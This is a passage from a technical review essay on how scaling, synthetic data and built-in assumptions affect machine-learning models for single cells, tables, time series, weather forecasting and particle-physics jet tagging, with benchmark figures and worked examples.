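Training loss on single cells can nevertheless fall as predictably as it does on text. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, compressed each cell into eight codes and trained transformers to predict the next code in a series of cells of the same type. They varied the number of parameters from 1.3 million to 84 million and the number of training cells from 38 million to 362 million, and fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text:

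L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of cells. For four runs left out of the fit, the formula predicted the loss to within 0.5%. Both exponents are larger than those for text, but the formula gives a loss of about 2.96 with 84 million parameters and 362 million cells, which unlimited scaling would reduce by only about 2%.

Lower loss did improve performance on the task closest to the training, which was generating realistic cells of a given type. As one model's loss fell from 3.61 to 3.09, the correlation between the average generated cell and the average real cell rose from 0.947 to 0.960. The best possible score with this compression was about 0.964.

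The team also measured the loss on untreated cells from a perturbation benchmark. That loss fell sharply for the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of training and ended higher than it began, even as the main loss kept falling. This happened at every size of model and dataset, likely because the model increasingly adapted to the atlas's mix of tissues, which differs from the benchmark's narrow set of cells. Sharipov and colleagues have not yet trained the model to predict perturbations, so they do not know how much this would affect those predictions.

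PerturbDiff gives more direct evidence about perturbations. Yuan's team trained versions of different sizes on PBMC, and the 114-million-parameter version gave the best and most stable results. The 239-million-parameter version improved at first but got worse with more training, which the team attributes to overfitting. PBMC has 9.7 million cells but covers only 90 perturbations, so a large model can easily memorise those perturbations. This result from one model on one dataset does not rule out better returns from scale with more varied data.

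Pretraining did help PerturbDiff when data were scarce. The team pretrained it on 61 million atlas cells together with the training cells from all three perturbation datasets, then adapted it using only 1% or 5% of the PBMC cells. It did much better than a version without pretraining, and the advantage shrank as data grew. But the pretraining mixture included perturbed cells, so the result does not isolate the value of the atlas. The smaller samples also kept some cells for every perturbation, so the experiment shows only that pretraining can make up for having few cells per perturbation, which is easier than making up for missing perturbations.

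Variety in the training data may matter more than the number of cells. Sharipov and his co-authors describe two other studies from 2026 that suggest this. One found that models predicted a perturbation's effects better when the training data showed it in more cell types or conditions, while the number of cells mattered little. In the other, larger versions of a model called X-Cell predicted changes in gene activity better only up to about 1.6 billion parameters, although the largest had 3.1 billion. Its developers attributed this to a lack of variety in their data, which had about 10,700 combinations of perturbation and cellular context.

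A third study, by DenAdel and colleagues, found that performance levelled off with a fraction of a 22-million-cell dataset. Sharipov's team replies that a plateau can also appear because a model is too small to use more data. That is possible but unlikely for large models under the team's own formula, because at 22 million cells the size penalty exceeds the data penalty only for models with fewer than about a million parameters.

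### Why lower loss may not predict an experiment

Suppose genes A and B are always active together in an atlas of undisturbed cells. A model can lower its loss by predicting one from the other. But A might switch on B, B might switch on A, or another gene might switch on both. The cells could look the same in all three cases, and the model would then have the same loss. If an experimenter switches off A, however, B will switch off only in the first case.

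A lower training loss therefore shows that a model has learned more about which genes are active together in the cells it was trained on. That helps it generate realistic cells, but it does not show that the model has learned what causes what. Perturbation experiments provide causal information directly. Networks of protein interactions and catalogues of gene functions provide it less directly, by recording the results of earlier experiments. This is probably why perturbation data and these records improved predictions more than atlases did. The number of different perturbations that laboratories have measured, and the variety of cells they used, should predict progress on this task better than the total number of cells.

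## Tables and time series: whether structure can be supplied through synthetic data

Models of proteins and cells depend on slow laboratory experiments for much of their data. For ordinary tables, developers can instead write a program that generates synthetic tables and train a transformer on them. Models trained this way now lead the main benchmarks, ahead of methods that had dominated for about 20 years.

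### Why tables are hard for the language recipe

The usual task with a table is to predict one column, the label, from the other columns, the features. A bank might have a row for each past loan, with the customer's age and income as features and whether the customer repaid as the label. A model learns from these rows and predicts the label for new loans.

The same value can mean different things in different tables, whereas a word means much the same thing in every document, as Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. A 7 might be the acidity of a soil sample or the number of people in a household, so learning about 7s in one table doesn't help a model with the other. The order of the rows and columns doesn't help either, because shuffling them leaves the information unchanged. Most tables are also small. On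 OpenML, a popular dataset-sharing website, 76% have fewer than 10,000 rows.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small corrections, have long been the standard method for tables. Suppose a program has to predict the monthly rent of four flats from their size. It starts by predicting the average rent, 900, for each one.

| Size (m²) | Actual rent | Starting prediction | After one tree | After two trees |
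|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 | 900 | 775 | 729 |
| 50 | 700 | 900 | 775 | 729 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,025 | 979 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 900 | 1,025 | 1,163 |

The program then looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the predictions that are too high from those that are too low, which here is whether the flat is larger than 65 m². On average, the smaller flats cost 250 less than predicted and the larger ones 250 more. The program applies only half of each correction, because small steps make it less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and the question this time is whether the flat is larger than 90 m². Real models use hundreds of trees, each with several questions. The method is called "gradient" boosting because each tree approximates the change in the predictions that would reduce the loss fastest.

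Trees have a useful inductive bias for tables. Each split only tests whether a value lies above a threshold, so it makes no difference whether a column is in metres or feet. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, and it can represent a sudden jump, such as a discount that starts at age 65.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, found that trees were still ahead on medium-sized tables, even before counting their faster training. They altered the datasets to see what widened or narrowed the gap. Useless columns harmed ordinary neural networks more than trees, and the networks also struggled with irregular patterns. Another cause was that ordinary networks are indifferent to rotations of the data. They learn about as well if someone replaces age and income with mixtures of the two, while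 trees do much worse. This indifference is useful for molecules, but it is the wrong assumption for tables because real columns usually mean something on their own.

### Learning from invented tables

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed expressing assumptions about data as a program that generates examples. Hollmann and colleagues applied this idea in TabPFN, which they first released in 2022.

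To make a table, TabPFN's generator draws a random diagram of causes and effects, called a structural causal model. It assigns random numbers to the starting points, then computes every later quantity from its causes, using some noise and randomly chosen functions, including small neural networks and decision trees. It then picks some quantities as features and one as the label, and leaves out the rest, so a feature can be a cause of the label, an effect of it, or neither. The 2025 version was trained on about 100 million such tables, each with its own diagram.

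During training, the transformer receives a whole table with some of the labels hidden and learns to predict them from the labelled rows. When a user later gives it a real table with some labels missing, it fills them in in a single pass, without changing its parameters. This is in-context learning, the same ability that lets a language model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

The architecture also suits tables. In the 2025 version, each cell has its own token, which exchanges information with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column. The order of the rows and columns makes no difference. In some later models, column order can affect the predictions, so they average them over several shuffled copies of the table.

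### Why the result is approximately Bayesian

Bayesian prediction weighs each possible explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. TabPFN learns to approximate this by minimising the same kind of loss as a language model, averaged over the artificial tables:

L = average of −ln q(y | x, D)

D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row, y is its true label, and q is the probability the network gives to that label. *ZEUS* (2025) explains that minimising this loss amounts to bringing the network's predictions as close as possible to the Bayesian ones for that family of tables.

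Suppose every artificial table has one yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no label. In half of the tables the label matches the feature 80% of the time, and in the other half only 20% of the time. A new table has two labelled rows, and both match. Among 1,000 artificial tables, 320 of the usually matching kind and 20 of the other kind would start this way. The third row matches in 256 of the 320 and 4 of the 20, which is 260 out of 340, or 76%. A network trained on these tables gets its lowest loss by predicting 76%, which is what Bayes' rule gives, so nobody has to program the rule.

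If the designer instead makes only a tenth of the tables the usually matching kind, the same two rows lead to a prediction of 58%. The difference comes entirely from the designer's assumption about which tables are common.

A real network only approximates this ideal. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer's answers with the exact Bayesian answers on a related statistical problem, in cases simple enough to calculate, and found them very close.

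### From 10,000 rows to a million

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. On the classification tasks, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. Scores were scaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. A tuned TabPFN averaged 0.952, while CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, averaged 0.822. The 2.8 seconds exclude pretraining, which is done once and took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

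The first TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from the company Prior Labs, describes a model that handles a million rows and up to 6,000 features. The model has 220 million parameters, compared with 7 to 11 million for the 2025 version.

Several rivals now use the same approach. The table below gives their ratings from October 2026, as listed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The TabArena benchmark has 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 candidates (*TabArena*, 2025). BeyondArena has 142 datasets, with up to a million training rows and harder tests. Both use Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

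| Model | Approach | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular-L | Pretrained | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| Causilo | Pretrained | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network trained on each table | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
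| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

By these ratings, Kumo Tabular-L should beat tuned LightGBM about 96% of the time on TabArena and 83% of the time on BeyondArena. Its lead over LimiX-2 on TabArena is negligible. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik et al., 2026), written by the model's developers, reports that the model wins 49% of direct comparisons with LimiX-2. It predicts about 36 times faster than LimiX-2 on the same hardware.

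The computation needed to read a table's labelled rows grows with the square of their number, so ten times as many rows can take a hundred times as long. Above 200,000 rows, each pass of Kumo Tabular reads only a sample. A user who needs many predictions from one table can save the results of reading it. With 10,000 rows and ten features, this cut the 2025 TabPFN's prediction time on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds.

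### Where training on the table itself still wins

*Beyond IID* (June 2026), which introduced BeyondArena, compared three pretrained models with eight conventional ones. The pretrained models were clearly best on half of the datasets, matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and were clearly worse on the remaining 42 datasets. Some of the researchers also develop TabPFN or a rival pretrained model, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these failures.

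Two conditions explained most of the losses: more than 100,000 training rows, and grouped data, where the model must predict outcomes for a group missing from its training rows, such as a new hospital. Tables with dates or many columns had also looked difficult, but mainly because many of them were large.

Prior Labs responded partly by changing its generator, which now produces tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 then matched the best conventional models on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows. The company also enlarged the model and gave it each row's group in some datasets, so the new synthetic tables may explain only part of the improvement. Conventional neural networks, tuned and combined, still did best on grouped data overall and on large tables. Kumo Tabular, released later, also has its lowest ranks on those two kinds of data.

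Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, increased the training data for eight real tasks, including flight delays and bank fraud, from 10,000 rows to as many as 10 million. Boosted trees and conventional networks improved at similar rates. On all but one task, a single scaling exponent shared by all of these methods fitted the results almost as well as a separate exponent for each, so the better methods mostly had a constant-factor advantage.

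The pretrained models varied more. Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 benefited from extra rows more consistently than older models, in some cases improving up to about a million rows. But adding rows could make predictions worse when the test data differed strongly from the training data, for instance because they came from a later period. Including examples closer to the test conditions raised accuracy but did not stop it from falling as the number of rows grew. Conventional networks generally held steady or improved when the team used such examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

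Pretrained models do not always perform better on small tables, either. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a 2026 comparison on medical records, found no overall advantage for them.

### Scale or human assumptions

The Kumo Tabular family is the best evidence that scaling helps. Its three models have 27, 61 and 214 million parameters and were trained on about 39, 71 and 138 million synthetic tables, respectively. Their TabArena ratings rise with size, from 1,797 to 1,898 to 1,957, and accuracy also improved with size on all eight benchmarks in the study. The largest model took about 11,600 GPU-hours to train, roughly 15 times as many as the smallest. Model size and training increased together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

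However, size is a poor guide to performance across model families. *TabFM* (2026) describes a Google model with 400 million parameters. Causilo has almost the same TabArena rating, although *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) lists it among models with fewer than 50 million. *LoopICL* (2026) reports that a single block of layers, applied repeatedly, matched much larger models. This suggests that models for tables need many steps of computation more than room to store facts, since artificial tables contain no facts about the world worth remembering.

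More artificial data also helps only up to a point. Extra tables from the same generator bring the network closer to the Bayesian prediction for that generator. If real tables follow patterns that the generator rarely produces, the error from this mismatch becomes part of the floor, E, in the scaling law. *Mitra* (2025) found that gains levelled off beyond 12 layers and about 37 million artificial tables, as one would expect near such a limit. Kumo Tabular kept improving past both figures, but it used a different generator and architecture.

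In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) report more than 6,000 training runs of a simplified TabPFN. Results kept improving with more compute, but making the best use of it also required training on artificial tables with more rows and columns. Performance on artificial test tables was best when more of the compute went into a larger model, while performance on real tables was best when more went into training data. A developer who chose a model size using only the loss on artificial tables would therefore pick one too large for real tables.

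Cheng and colleagues tested the value of better assumptions most directly, by changing only the synthetic data generator of an existing model, TabICLv2, and keeping its architecture. The new generator used a wider range of functions, made some categories much rarer than others, as in real data, and dropped a step that had distorted numerical labels. Without adding parameters, this raised the TabArena rating on tasks with numerical labels by 228 points, about two thirds of the gain from all their changes. On classification, it added only 12 of the 76 points gained, and the rest came from changes to the architecture. The 228 is a rough figure because TabArena has just 13 datasets with numerical labels.

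TabPFN's success therefore comes mainly from human assumptions. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, likewise traces its inductive bias mainly to the artificial tasks rather than the architecture. Sutskever called built-in assumptions "extra training data in disguise", and TabPFN's developers supply theirs openly as training data. But these assumptions are very broad. They specify how tables in general might arise, and leave the network to discover how to learn from one. Hollmann and colleagues present this as another case of learned methods replacing hand-made ones, which is also fair, because nobody designed the procedure the network uses to make predictions.

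Training only on artificial tables also keeps test tables out of the training data, but developers can still adjust a generator until its benchmark scores rise. Hog and colleagues measured a similar effect when they chose model settings by their scores on a few real datasets. The scores were too optimistic, and the bias fell to the level of ordinary noise only when they used 8 datasets for one metric and 20 for another.

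The method should carry over to other fields where people can write a data generator broad enough to include something close to the truth. That was feasible for tables because a few kinds of function and noise cover many of them. But predicting the effect of switching off a particular gene depends on specific biological facts, which a random diagram of causes and effects would not contain.

### Forecasting time series

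A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity demand. Order matters, as it does in text, but the numbers again have no fixed meaning from one series to the next. In 2022, several early transformers designed for forecasting did worse on standard benchmarks than simple linear models, which predict each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. Adding a language model did not necessarily help either. Rezaee describes an experiment that removed the language model from three well-known forecasters, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

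Developers then began to pretrain transformers on large collections of numerical series. Amazon's Chronos rounds each value in a series to one of a few thousand levels and treats each level as a token. Google's TimesFM uses short stretches of a series as tokens. Both can forecast a new series without further training. Their training data was mostly real, and synthetic series made up about 10% of the mixture for the original Chronos and 20% for the original TimesFM.

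TabPFN shows that a model may be able to forecast without training on real time series. A user can turn a series into a table by giving each moment a row, with features such as the hour and day of the week. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, with no additional training on time series, beat the company's own specialised forecaster on fev-bench, a standard forecasting benchmark. So assumptions designed for tables also helped with forecasting, at least once someone had chosen suitable features.

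The evidence on whether larger models forecast better is mixed. Larger versions of the original Chronos were more accurate, but TimesFM 2.5, released in 2025, improved on its predecessor with 200 million parameters instead of 500 million. *It's TIME* (2026) reports that gains on popular benchmarks have been slowing, which makes it hard to distinguish real progress from noise and quirks of the tests.

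Leaked test data make the rankings even harder to trust. A benchmark series may have been in a model's pretraining data, and a person is unlikely to recognise it from columns of numbers. Related series can also leak information about the test data. A model pretrained on French electricity demand during a cold week already has information about German demand that week. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that researchers have shown a significant effect from leaked test sets only in isolated cases, and that the effect of related series is largely unknown.

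The safest way to test a pretrained forecaster is on data recorded after its pretraining ended. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) introduced TimesX, a benchmark that developers can keep updating with newer data for this purpose. The performance of two pretrained forecasters changed by less than 2% between data from before and after June 2024. But their documented training data ruled out leakage in both periods, so the result mainly indicates that the later data were about as easy to forecast as the earlier data. It does not measure how much leakage has helped other models.

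## Weather and particle physics: learning from data that physical theory produced

Designers of synthetic tables have to guess how real tables arise, but researchers in weather forecasting and particle physics already have programs that simulate events from known physical laws. Networks trained on these simulations can work without much physics built into their architecture, because the training data already contain a lot of it.

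### Where the weather data come from

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, with a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for every cell. A program uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate those values a few minutes ahead, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. Small errors in the starting values grow quickly, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physical model, makes about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. The spread of this ensemble shows how uncertain the forecast is.

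Instruments never measure every cell. Weather services fill the gaps by combining new observations with the previous forecast, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. If the forecast for a town was 20 °C, and a thermometer given three times as much weight reads 22 °C, the estimate is 21.5 °C. The result for the whole globe is called an analysis. A reanalysis repeats the process for past decades with one version of the physical model, which turns patchy observations into a complete and consistent record. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, is the standard training set for learned weather models. Where instruments are sparse, its values come largely from the physical model's equations.

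ECMWF also runs its own learned model, AIFS. It trained the latest ensemble version on ERA5 and more recent analyses rather than directly on observations, so observations influenced that version only through the physical model.

Each AIFS forecast also starts from an analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF prepared to upgrade its physical model in 2026, the new analyses raised the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF had to fine-tune a new version of AIFS and launch it on the same day as the upgraded physical model.

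Google has begun to reduce this dependence. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also takes in satellite images and learns from weather stations, though it still needs an ECMWF analysis as input. Stations leave gaps in coverage that reanalysis fills, and the model's predictions were strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The team greatly reduced these biases by filling in 2,000 random locations for each hour with values from ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts.

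### How the designs differ

Most learned weather models take the last one or two snapshots of the atmosphere, predict the weather six hours later, and use that prediction as the next input. A ten-day forecast therefore takes 40 steps. The models differ mainly in how they pass information between locations on the globe and whether they produce one forecast or many.

GraphCast, a 2023 graph network from Google DeepMind, transfers data from a grid of latitudes and longitudes to a mesh of triangles spread almost evenly over the sphere. It passes information between connected points on the mesh, then transfers the result back to the grid. The mesh avoids the grid's crowding of points near the poles. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora instead cut the atmosphere into blocks and use a transformer that compares nearby blocks.

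GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a generative model. It starts from random noise, as SimpleFold does for proteins, so running it repeatedly produces an ensemble of forecasts. NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google, solves the equations for large-scale air movement, as conventional programs do, but uses a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes.

Google reported that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 96% of the targets in its original test. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), an NVIDIA model designed around the geometry of the sphere, nearly matched GenCast. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and an earlier FourCastNet in May 2026, and Google retired its GraphCast and GenCast forecasts in July.

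### The systems in use in 2026

| | AIFS ENS v2 (ECMWF) | WeatherNext 3 (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the ensemble | 51 | 64 |
| Length of forecast | 15 days | 15 days |
| New forecast | Every 6 hours | Every hour |
| Grid spacing near the surface | About 31 km | 5 to 10 km |
| Starting information | ECMWF analysis | ECMWF analysis and satellite images |

The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, forecasts of 38, 40 and 42 °C score 1.67, while three forecasts of 40 °C score 3. The score rewards an ensemble for being spread out when the outcome is uncertain.

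The first AIFS ensemble improved on the physical one by up to 25%, but ECMWF found that it did worse high in the atmosphere. The 2026 upgrade added data from higher altitudes. The version of AIFS that makes a single forecast now stays skilful in the lower stratosphere for three days longer than before, and it predicts wave heights with about 10% less error than the physical model. ECMWF still runs both kinds of model.

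AIFS has some simple physics built into its output layers, which prevent impossible values such as negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) attributes substantially better rain forecasts to these limits. Like permutation symmetry in atomic simulation, they add almost no computation. Scores do not always reflect other aspects of the physics. Clare and colleagues report that the 2026 version reproduces the large-scale rising and sinking of tropical air more realistically, but this did not directly improve its scores.

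WeatherNext 3 is about 5% better than its predecessor at forecasting conditions above the surface several days ahead, which adds about six hours of lead time at the same accuracy. Forecasting has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, so this improvement would normally have taken two and a half years, but it took a little over one. At weather stations left out of training, WeatherNext 3's short-range temperature error was up to 40% lower than the physical ensemble's.

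The gain for rain depends heavily on which measurements the model is tested against. It was 60% against a satellite product that the model had also trained on, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges.

Learned models need much less computation to run than physical models. Google's *WeatherNext 2* reports that its predecessor makes a forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, while a physical model would take hours on a supercomputer. NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3 enables fast and accurate large ensemble weather forecasting* reports a 60-day forecast in under four minutes, 60 times faster than ECMWF's ensemble. These figures exclude the computation used to train the learned models and to run the physical model that produces the reanalysis and each day's starting analysis.

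### Record-breaking weather

A physical model's equations still apply when the temperature passes an old record, but a network may never have been trained on such conditions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast on thousands of record hot, cold and windy events. The learned models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physical models remain indispensable for the most extreme events.

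Critics replied that the test favoured the physical model. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 36 or 42 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 39 °C, which is 3 °C too low if the record falls. A single physical forecast predicts one outcome or the other, so it sometimes gets the record right and sometimes raises a false alarm. A test limited to days when records fell leaves out the false alarms.

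*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score that recalibrates each model's forecasts before comparing them. GraphCast beat the physical forecast on this score for every variable, type of record and lead time tested.

Ensembles allow a more direct test because they give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for land areas in 2022. The table shows how much each ensemble improved on the physical one in predicting, three days ahead, whether a heat record would be broken. It also shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, at lead times from 12 hours to five days.

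| Ensemble | Improvement | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | – | 39–45% |
| Physical model with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction adjusts the physical forecasts using their errors in earlier years. It removed most of the missed records, so many of those misses came from biases that a forecaster can correct without a neural network. But the corrected ensemble also predicted records too often, and the learned models still did clearly better on the overall score.

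These results used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the learned models had trained on such analyses. The analysis contains 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead, the ranking varied with the measure and time of day. They also tested the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and WeatherNext 2 still beat the physical ensemble by 10% three days ahead. Both learned ensembles still missed about half of the station records entirely, while the physical one missed 62–63%.

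Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Two days ahead, all four beat the physical ensemble at the threshold of the old record, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the advantages shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three beat the physical ensemble, and a deliberately small version of GenCast did worse than it. At ten days, two of those three lost their advantage on the most extreme winds.

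The evidence is weakest for the most extreme heat. When the team set the threshold far beyond the old record, the learned models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases passed that threshold, and most of that advantage came from raising fewer false alarms, since the physical ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% higher than the physical ensemble's. The replies therefore refute the general claim that learned models cannot forecast records, but Engelke's narrower claim about the most extreme events could still be right.

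Missing information in the training data explains some failures better than the lack of equations does. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier learned models predicted the paths of tropical cyclones well but their strength poorly. Google then added direct records of cyclones to the training data. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the resulting model's three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind structure are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

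None of these tests covers a different climate. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that record-breaking weather in one place may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere. Building in some of the physical equations does not guarantee success in a new climate either. NeuralGCM's developers reported in 2024 that their hybrid model did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Its equations for air movement would still hold in a warmer world, but its neural network learned about clouds from the present climate.

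### Architecture, scale and training target

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained new versions of five weather models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and tested their six-hour forecasts on data from 2021. The table gives the size of each original model and the exponent describing how quickly the new version's error fell as it processed more data.

| Model | Main design | Original parameters | Data exponent |
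|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer | 1.3 billion | 0.51 |
| AIFS | Transformer on a graph | 255 million | 0.46 |
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | 276 million | 0.43 |
| GraphCast | Graph network | 37 million | 0.36 |
| SFNO | Wave patterns on a sphere | 433 million | 0.34 |

The transformers improved fastest. GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of data, but Aurora had overtaken it by 100 terabytes. This resembles the pattern in image recognition, where more structured networks did better early and transformers gained more from scale. GraphCast also did best for a given number of parameters, although it ran at only 1% of the chip's peak speed, compared with 37% for Aurora.

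However, "more data" here mostly means longer training. The 42 years contain only about 61,000 six-hourly snapshots. If each has about 70 fields, they take up roughly 18 terabytes in total, so a model that has processed 100 terabytes has gone through the same records five or six times. The exponents do not show what another 42 years of records would add, and nobody can speed up the collection of real weather data.

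It is also unclear how much of the progress in operational systems came from scale. WeatherNext 3's main transformer is wider and deeper than its predecessor's, making it about 2.4 times as large. But Google also added satellite images, a finer grid and 20 earlier years of ERA5 data, and Rasp and colleagues do not separate the effects.

The training target may have mattered more than the architecture. U-Cast, one of the ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested, uses a standard convolutional image network. Its developers first trained it to make a single forecast, then briefly trained it on CRPS, a score that rewards realistic uncertainty. It beat the physical ensemble at the old-record threshold for heat, cold and wind at every lead time. A fairly ordinary network can therefore do well on weather records if it is trained on ERA5 with a target like CRPS.

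### Simulated collisions

Particle physicists have a supply of data that weather forecasters lack. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), protons collide at nearly the speed of light. Physicists cannot directly observe the quarks and gluons that come out, because each turns into a narrow spray of other particles, called a jet. Jet tagging is the task of determining whether a jet came from something interesting, such as a Higgs boson, or from the far more common background.

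A simulator can supply the training examples. It calculates a collision from particle theory, tracks the particles as they decay and spread out, and imitates the detector's response. Every jet comes with a correct label because the simulator generated the particle that produced it. Unlike the random diagrams used to generate synthetic tables, the simulator follows specific laws that physicists have tested for decades.

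Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, trained transformers on JetClass, a public set with 100 million simulated training jets in ten classes. Each particle in a jet is a token. The formula used for text also fitted these results well:

L = 0.32 + 11.27/N^0.44 + 7.22/D^0.22

N is the number of parameters and D the number of jets. With 100 million jets and a very large model, the loss would be about 0.45, of which 0.13 is the penalty for limited data. Halving that penalty would take about 23 times as many jets, or 2.3 billion. Collecting that much data would be impossible in cell biology, but these jets are simulated, so the limit is the computing budget. Training repeatedly on the same jets also lowers the loss, but reaching a given loss this way takes about ten times as much compute as training on new jets.

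*Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics* (Vigl, 2026) describes a larger test for ATLAS, one of the LHC's main detectors. A transformer with 86 million parameters was trained on about 7.7 billion jets, using roughly 400 times the compute typical in the field, and its loss agreed with the scaling law's prediction. Vigl says past progress in jet tagging came mainly from better architectures and inputs, and argues that scale can now bring large gains without changing either.

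### Better inputs and a lower limit

Vigl and colleagues also varied the network's inputs. The simplest set contained only each particle's direction and its momentum perpendicular to the beam. The full set had 21 features per particle, including its type and the distance between its path and the collision point. That distance helps identify particles that travelled a short way before decaying.

| Input | Fitted limit on the loss | Data exponent |
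|---|---|---|
| Direction and momentum, 40 particles | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| All features, 10 particles | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| All features, 40 particles | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| All features, 128 particles | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Adding input features more than halved the limit but hardly changed the exponent. According to the fitted curves, a network with all the features needs only about 150,000 jets to outperform the simplest version trained on unlimited data. As with RNA counts, scaling cannot make up for information missing from the input. The extra features add information about each jet rather than an assumption about the answer, so they are not an inductive bias.

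The limit also depends on the simulator. JetClass uses a fast, simplified detector simulation. The ATLAS study used a full simulation for a related task and found that performance levelled off later. Vigl and colleagues suggest that the simulation's accuracy may be limiting the results.

### Relativistic symmetry

Jet-tagging networks can build in Lorentz symmetry, an exact symmetry from relativity. The laws of physics are the same for observers who face different directions or move at different constant speeds. These observers can measure different values for a particle's energy E and momentum p, but they measure the same mass m, which satisfies m² = E² − p² when the speed of light is set to 1. A network can respect the symmetry by basing its calculations on quantities, such as mass, that are the same for all these observers.

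The best evidence for building this symmetry into a network comes from small datasets. The 2022 LorentzNet paper reported that its network, which has the symmetry, was highly competitive after training on only a few thousand jets. That advantage matters less when a simulator can produce more data. Vigl and colleagues did not test such networks, so their results don't show whether the symmetry would improve the scaling exponent, as it seemed to in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments with atoms, or only reduce the data needed by a fixed share. In the talk, Vigl proposed fitting scaling laws for symmetric networks and a plain transformer on JetClass to compare them at equal compute, but gave no results.

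The contrast would be less sharp than it sounds, because even the simplest inputs in the table give a plain transformer invariance under two of the six basic Lorentz transformations. These inputs describe each particle's direction relative to the jet and its momentum across the beam, which stay the same if the whole event rotates around the beam or gains speed along it. The detector and the beam also have a fixed direction, so the recorded data do not fully share the symmetry of the underlying laws.

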